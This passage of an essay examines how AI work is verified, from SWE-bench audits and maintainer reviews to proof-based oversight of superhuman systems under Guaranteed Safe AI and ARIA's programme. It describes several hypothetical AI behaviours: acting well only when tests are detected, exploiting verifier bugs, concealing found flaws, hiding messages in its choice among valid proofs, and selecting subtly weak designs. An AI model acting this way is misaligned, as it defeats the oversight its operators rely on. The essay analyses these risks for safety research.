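The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If one result is always truly better and the experts make independent mistakes, each expert would pick the better result only about 82% of the time. An automatic grader, itself a trained model, agreed with the experts 66% of the time. This is close to the rate at which the experts agreed with one another, but even the experts are far less reliable than a verifier that is almost never fooled.

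*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also used human evaluators for its benchmark of freelance projects. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) instead gave every task a program that checks the result. Designers can write such programs for quite realistic office work if they prepare the files and decide in advance what a correct result looks like, but an accountant with a new client has no such program.

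Automatic grading can also mean grading by another language model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes tests in use in late 2026, includes a language model that checks whether two answers are equal. So a simple program may not be enough even to compare an answer with a stored one.

### Code that passes its tests

Software provides the best measurements of the gap between passing an automatic test and satisfying an expert. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each problem without seeing the tests that grade its code.

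METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%.

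Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the problem. The result shows that the tests were a poor substitute for review. Because the models had one attempt, without the feedback human contributors usually get, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the result doesn't show that current models can't write acceptable code.

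A smaller, earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time on 18 tasks from two large projects, but working code often wasn't usable as it stood because of its formatting, general quality or lack of tests.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

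- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that had not seen the problems or their solutions in training would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from its training data. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

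OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description omitted.

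Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is meant to measure directly whether a maintainer would accept a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the grading combines unit tests with written criteria and other checks. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. One criterion is thoroughness, so if the same bug appears in two places and the user mentions only one, the model should fix both.

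In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This figure averages partial scores, so it isn't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

In 80% of the tasks, the developers' reference solution differs from the change that the project had accepted, often because reviewers found subtle faults in that change. During one audit, an AI agent found a security hole in accepted code. So although expert approval is a stricter standard than passing the tests, it doesn't prove that the code is right.

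### What human checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Catalini and colleagues expect profits to move to whatever stays scarce, such as reliable ground truth and the ability to insure against bad outcomes.

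This model is theoretical, but the GDPval figures illustrate how review time and rework time combine. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, reviewing a model's attempt takes one hour, and the expert redoes the task if the attempt isn't good enough. In 2025 the best model matched or beat the human result 47.6% of the time. At that rate the average task would take 1 + 0.524 × 7 hours, or about 4.7 hours, a saving of one third. Cutting the review to five minutes would only reduce the average to about 3.8 hours, because most of the time goes on redoing failed work.

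If the model succeeded 95% of the time, the average would be 81 minutes with an hour's review and 26 minutes with a five-minute review. Quick checking therefore becomes more valuable as models improve. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always makes the right decision, which is doubtful when experts agree only 71% of the time.

When work comes with a certificate, verification takes human time only for checking the statement or specification. The model by Catalini and colleagues therefore fits contract review better than mathematics, where the costs of automation and verification have both fallen.

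### Whether AI learns what is easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He describes the ideal task as having five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that verifiability is the best predictor of what neural networks will learn to do well.

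None of these properties requires soundness. Wei says that anyone can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works, but a layperson who clicks through the site won't notice that it leaks passwords. A check like this can still be good enough for training, so AI may learn a task that has no certificate.

Progress in 2026 fits the prediction in areas where checking is easy. AI systems have proved famous theorems in Lean and done well on tasks where a program can measure performance. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a benchmark that removes the key code from published computer science papers and challenges agents to write better code. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 papers.

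Models have also made progress on work that is harder to check. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take professionals several hours. But models do much worse on other tests of professional work. In early November, the best model scored 12% on the benchmark introduced in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

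These scores are weak evidence about the effect of checkability, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. GDPx covers chip design and cybersecurity as well as law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they chose fields where the most capable models would be most valuable. A fairer test would compare tasks that take professionals equally long but differ in how easy their results are to check.

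Wei's evidence also has a selection problem. Wei cites the many benchmarks that AI has solved, but notes that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. If AI improved at work that nobody can grade reliably, this would hardly affect benchmark scores. Wei's prediction is plausible as an account of training, but the record of solved benchmarks would look much the same if checkability mattered less than Wei thinks.

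### Whole jobs and their parts

Very few whole jobs could consist of certified work. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, and at most 9% of tasks have a perfect verification score, so the average occupation has fewer than two such tasks. Even data entry, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found most suitable for reinforcement learning, scored 76 out of 100 on their overall index.

Many more jobs contain a part that a program can check. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. One tax break requires her to have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. If she had lived there for several years before moving out, the five-year period would include about 34 months of residence for the October sale and 31 for the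 January one. A program could certify from the dates and the rule that both sales meet the two-year requirement.

An AI agent got this right but didn't warn Anna that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027 if the sale was delayed. A certificate for its answer would have been valid, but the advice would still have been incomplete. Certifying part of a job gives the expert more time for the rest, but the most serious mistakes may be in the part that isn't certified.

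Proofs that take less work to write could also turn some partial tests into certificates. METR's maintainers rejected some changes because they broke other code. Requiring a proof that the other functions still behaved as before would have caught those faults. Companies have rarely had a reason to pay for such proofs on ordinary software, but AI systems can now write many of them, though each still needs a specification. A proof wouldn't have helped with the changes that the maintainers rejected for being hard to read.

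For tasks that depend on expert judgement, proofs that take less computation help only if the experts can agree on a precise rule to replace their judgement. For example, if a tax authority published its rules as a program, software could certify more of a tax return. Medicine and experimental science would probably change least, because no proof can show today whether a patient will be alive in five years.

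## What certificates contribute to the oversight of superhuman systems

People can usually check one another's work because they know about as much as the person who did it. This becomes harder when an AI system is more capable than anyone who supervises it. An expert may miss a subtle error, and a learned verifier may wrongly accept an argument that is more persuasive than any in its training data. Tests can also mislead. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a deceptive system might recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well only when it detects them.

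A sound verifier doesn't have this weakness, because soundness covers every prover, however powerful. If a system far more capable than any mathematician falsely claims that the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78 is 4, the verifier rejects the claim as it would a student's. People who use the verifier don't need to know whether the system is honest or how far its abilities exceed their own.

### What the argument depends on

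If the verifier is very unlikely to accept any wrong answer, a user can rely on an answer it accepts, whoever supplied it. This holds only if the verifier is still sound when it runs on a real computer, the specification matches what the user wants, and the user relies only on what the proof established.

Bugs in the verifier matter more as provers become more capable. AI models helped find several flaws in Lean's checkers in 2026, and a dishonest system could exploit such a flaw instead of reporting it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

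Arguments such as Kilian's are a poor fit for superhuman systems because they are sound only if the prover can't break a hash function. This assumes a limit on the abilities of a system that people don't trust, an assumption that a Lean proof doesn't need.

The specification may also have gaps, since audits of formal statements found some that experts had overlooked. An ordinary programmer may never come across such a gap, but a system that searches widely for anything the verifier will accept is more likely to find it.

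Users can also overestimate what a proof covers without anyone misleading them. Suppose a system delivers a sorting program with a proof that the output is always the sorted version of the input. The program could still copy every list to somebody else's server, so a user who runs it on confidential records is relying on more than the proof established.

Soundness doesn't protect against a system that holds back, either. If a user asks for a security flaw in some code and the system reports none, it may have found one and kept quiet. A proof that the code has no flaw would rule that out, but if the system doesn't supply a proof, the user can't tell whether it couldn't or chose not to.

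### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, a way to apply proofs to systems that act in the physical world. It has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the system gave a particular output. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the output meets the specification according to the world model, and blocks any output that fails.

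Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The water stands at 9.2 metres, and the specification requires it to stay below 10. According to the world model, rivers raise the level by 0 to 0.3 metres an hour. The system proposes to release enough water to lower the level by 0.1 metres an hour for three hours. In the worst case the water reaches 9.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 9.8 metres, so the verifier accepts the plan. If the same plan ran for five hours, the water could reach 10.2 metres, so the verifier would reject it. The check is the same however the system found the plan.

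In the terms of self-proving models, the world model and the specification together define the ground truth F*. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Near the bottom of the scale | In the middle | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | causal models that experts have fully audited | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
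| Safety specification | the intuitions of human judges | hand-written rules for limited properties | everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | improvised tests | automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | a proven limit on the probability of failure |

Strong guarantees need a verifier near the top of the proposal's scale. People wouldn't have to understand the proofs, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them. The verifier is the least speculative part of the proposal, because proof assistants already work this way. Critics have focused on the world model and the specification.

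### What ARIA is building

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple directed it at first, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with him, has since taken over.

ARIA first planned to show that advanced AI could run things like power grids under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. But in November 2025 ARIA cancelled a phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the phase's £18 million to software for writing and checking formal models,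 and later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems.

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects by October 2026, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

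Ammann cites an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, as a precedent for this work. In that programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which now send over the internet the data they once sent over dedicated wires.

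Unlike the proofs a self-proving model produces, a verified firewall's proof covers every message that could arrive, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker far more skilled than the people who built it. The firewall also works against an AI system that nobody controls, whereas a gatekeeper works only if somebody can make the system submit its outputs. The change of plan therefore moves the programme closer to what proofs can do now, but further from overseeing powerful systems directly.

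In March 2026 Paradise listed a related project, a proof system for an "AI Scientist", among the plans for future work, with Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Oliver Richardson and Avishay Tal as collaborators. It may use several provers, which would let a verifier compare their answers. No paper on it seems to have appeared yet. An open question is how it will handle claims that depend on experiments, since a program can't check from a report whether a trial took place.

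### Harm has no formal definition

"Don't harm anyone" is harder to write as a specification than the limit of 10 metres. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, so whoever writes the specification would have to decide whether it counts as misinformation.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They also see a danger in replacing harm with something easier to measure. The measure may correlate with harm in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

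One of their replies is to specify less. A laboratory could have a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, without needing a general theory of harm. Another reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but an engineer can require that a car never hit anything in its path. Designers can also choose conditions stricter than safety requires, as long as meeting them is enough to be safe.

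These replies work for many specific dangers, but they help less with new ones, which a superhuman system is especially likely to produce. For example, if a system designs a new pathogen, a list of known pathogens won't include it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is a fair reply to anyone who proposes a different formal goal, such as a reward function. It is weaker against human review, because reviewers can recognise some harms they couldn't have defined beforehand.

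### The world model may be wrong

The proof about the dam assumes that the rivers never raise the water by more than 0.3 metres an hour. If a storm raises it by 0.5 metres an hour, the approved three-hour plan takes the level to 10.4 metres, even though the proof is valid.

Dickson argues that this will always limit proofs about physical systems. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Proofs about biology would be harder still. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may act on it for years.

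Dickson's objection does not apply to the synthesiser with a fixed list because, as a reader replied, nobody needs to simulate a body to check whether a machine is making a known pathogen. It does apply to another system that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model has to be true but doesn't have to be precise. The dam's model gives a range for the inflow, and the guarantee holds as long as the real inflow stays within it. The post also recommends a monitor that compares events with the model and switches to a simple backup controller if they disagree. In the storm, the water would be at 9.6 metres after one hour, above the model's maximum of 9.4 for that time. The monitor would then have another hour to open the gates before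 the water reached 10 metres.

A wider range makes the model safer but the system less useful. If the model allows for an inflow of 0.5 metres an hour, a three-hour plan has to release more than twice as much water as the approved one, usually for no reason. This tradeoff is worse when the model has to cover people's behaviour. A model that lets people do anything is certainly true, but hardly any plan can be proved safe in it.

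Small modelling errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With one step an hour and ε = 0.1%, the lower bound on safety is 97.6% for a day but only 49% for a 30-day month. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

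The formula assumes a known ε that still holds when the system chooses the actions. A capable system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may select plans that lead to the situations where the model is wrong, much as Goodhart's law predicts for specifications. A monitor helps only if people can observe the error while there is still time to act. These conditions may hold at a dam, but they probably don't after somebody has released a virus.

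Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the system's weights, where nobody can audit it, and an unaudited simulator ranks near the bottom of their own scale for world models.

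In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. A written model does at least let a hydrologist dispute the assumption of 0.3 metres an hour, which is a real advantage for a dam. It is less clear that anybody could adequately review the assumptions in a model of a whole society.

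### Side effects

If the released water floods a village downstream, the system has still met its specification, because the specification covers only the water level behind the dam. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification. This requirement doesn't help here, because nobody included the village in the specification or the world model.

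An engineer who thinks of the village can add a second condition. Some researchers have proposed general limits on how much a system may change its surroundings, to catch effects that nobody thought of. Ammann's thesis describes a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. This avoids blaming the system for a flood that would have occurred anyway, but it still requires a definition of a harmful outcome. A limit on all change would need no such definition, but it could forbid much of what people want the system to do, because opening a gate, for example, changes the river.

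### Choosing among valid answers

Many tasks have more than one correct answer, and the general definition by Amit and colleagues allows for this. Soundness then guarantees that an accepted answer is correct, but it doesn't restrict which correct answer the system gives.

A dishonest system could hide a message in its choice among valid proofs. For the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78, the pairs (−11, 13) and (28, −33) are both valid proofs, and adding 39 to the first number while subtracting 46 from the second always gives another. If the system and an accomplice agreed on a code for 1,024 of these pairs, it could send a ten-bit message by choosing one. An answer that puts 20 jobs in order, when every order is acceptable, could carry about 61 bits, enough for a short password. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists hidden content of this kind among the common objections.

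The choice can also do damage without carrying a message. Suppose a thousand designs for a chip meet the specification and ten of them have a weakness that the specification doesn't mention. Picking a valid design at random would give a weak one 1% of the time. A system that selected for the weakness could produce a weak design every time, each with a valid proof. An error rate measured on honest systems would therefore not predict how often such a system produces weak designs.

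Sometimes the verifier can remove the prover's choice among valid answers by adding a rule that only one of them meets. For the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78, which is 2, it could require the first multiplier to be at least 0 and less than 78/2 = 39. Only (28, −33) meets that condition, and checking it takes almost no computation. For a chip, the rule might be to accept only the smallest design that meets the specification, but the prover would then have to prove that no smaller design works, and such claims often have no known short certificate.

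Yes-or-no questions avoid most of the problem. The Riemann hypothesis is either true or false, so the system can choose only what goes into the 17 million lines of proof. A cautious user could check the proof on an isolated computer, keep the result and never read the proof itself. But a chip design is useful only if somebody builds it, so people can't discard the part that the system chose.

### What it costs to require proofs

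A company that acts only on proved answers has to reject all others, including many correct ones. It also has to pay for the specification and the proofs. Researchers call this burden a safety tax. If the company's competitors don't require proofs, it may lose business to them, which gives it a reason to drop the requirement.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the extra effort of verification to fall over time, because developers can reuse the same specification and verification methods for new models, whereas they have to repeat tests for each one. Their expectation is plausible for a firewall or a chip, but less so for a payroll system.

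Proofs can also make a system more useful. For example, a coding agent wrote fast SAT solvers for Green and colleagues that were safe to use only because a checker examined their answers. ARIA hopes guarantees will similarly make AI usable in fields such as energy, where companies won't let it make decisions without them. In these cases a company would have a commercial reason to ask for proofs.

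For a general-purpose assistant, the tax would be very high. Most of what people ask it has no formal specification, so a rule that it may give only proved answers would stop it from doing most of its work. Hopes for an agreement on gatekeepers have declined, which is consistent with this, although Ammann doesn't say that the tax was the reason.

### Tasks that nobody can describe

In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to carry it out. Their paper ends with an open question about tasks for which the verifier doesn't have the description, as when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do.

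Mathematics shows that not knowing how to do a task isn't always an obstacle to checking the result. Before November 2026 nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians could read the statement, and Lean's kernel already defined what would count as a proof. In a sense they even had a description of the computation, which was to try every possible proof in order of length. That search would have been hopeless to run, but the verifier only needed the description of a successful result.

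The difficulty begins when people can't describe a successful result either:

| What people can describe | Example | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| every step of the method | Euclid's algorithm on two numbers | that the system followed the steps |
| a correct result | a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | the result itself |
| an outcome that they will see later | whether patients recover | past predictions, on average |
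| none of these | whether a plan for governing powerful AI is wise | isolated parts, such as its arithmetic |

When people can observe outcomes later, labelled examples can replace a description, however superhuman the system's method is. But an average over past cases gives no protection against a system that predicts honestly until a decision matters and then lies.

It isn't obvious what a sound protocol would mean for the last row of the table. Soundness is defined relative to F*, so a theorem needs some access to F*, whether through a formula, examples or people who can recognise a good answer. Debate and the protocols that consult human judgement rely on people for this access. They could extend checking to plans that are too long for anyone to review, but only if people can judge the parts correctly.

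An AI system could help people write the missing description by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions disagree, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. This would probably help with a dam, where an engineer who sees the village on a map will understand at once what was missing. But with a plan for governing AI, people might not be able to tell whether a proposed specification is good. A dishonest system could then propose one with a gap and later prove, correctly, that its plan meets that specification.

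Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over proving, and part of the ARIA programme aims to help people examine them. Her thesis also leaves open whether advanced models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. The proof checker works whether or not they do, but people who rely on those models to draft the specifications need them to stay steerable.
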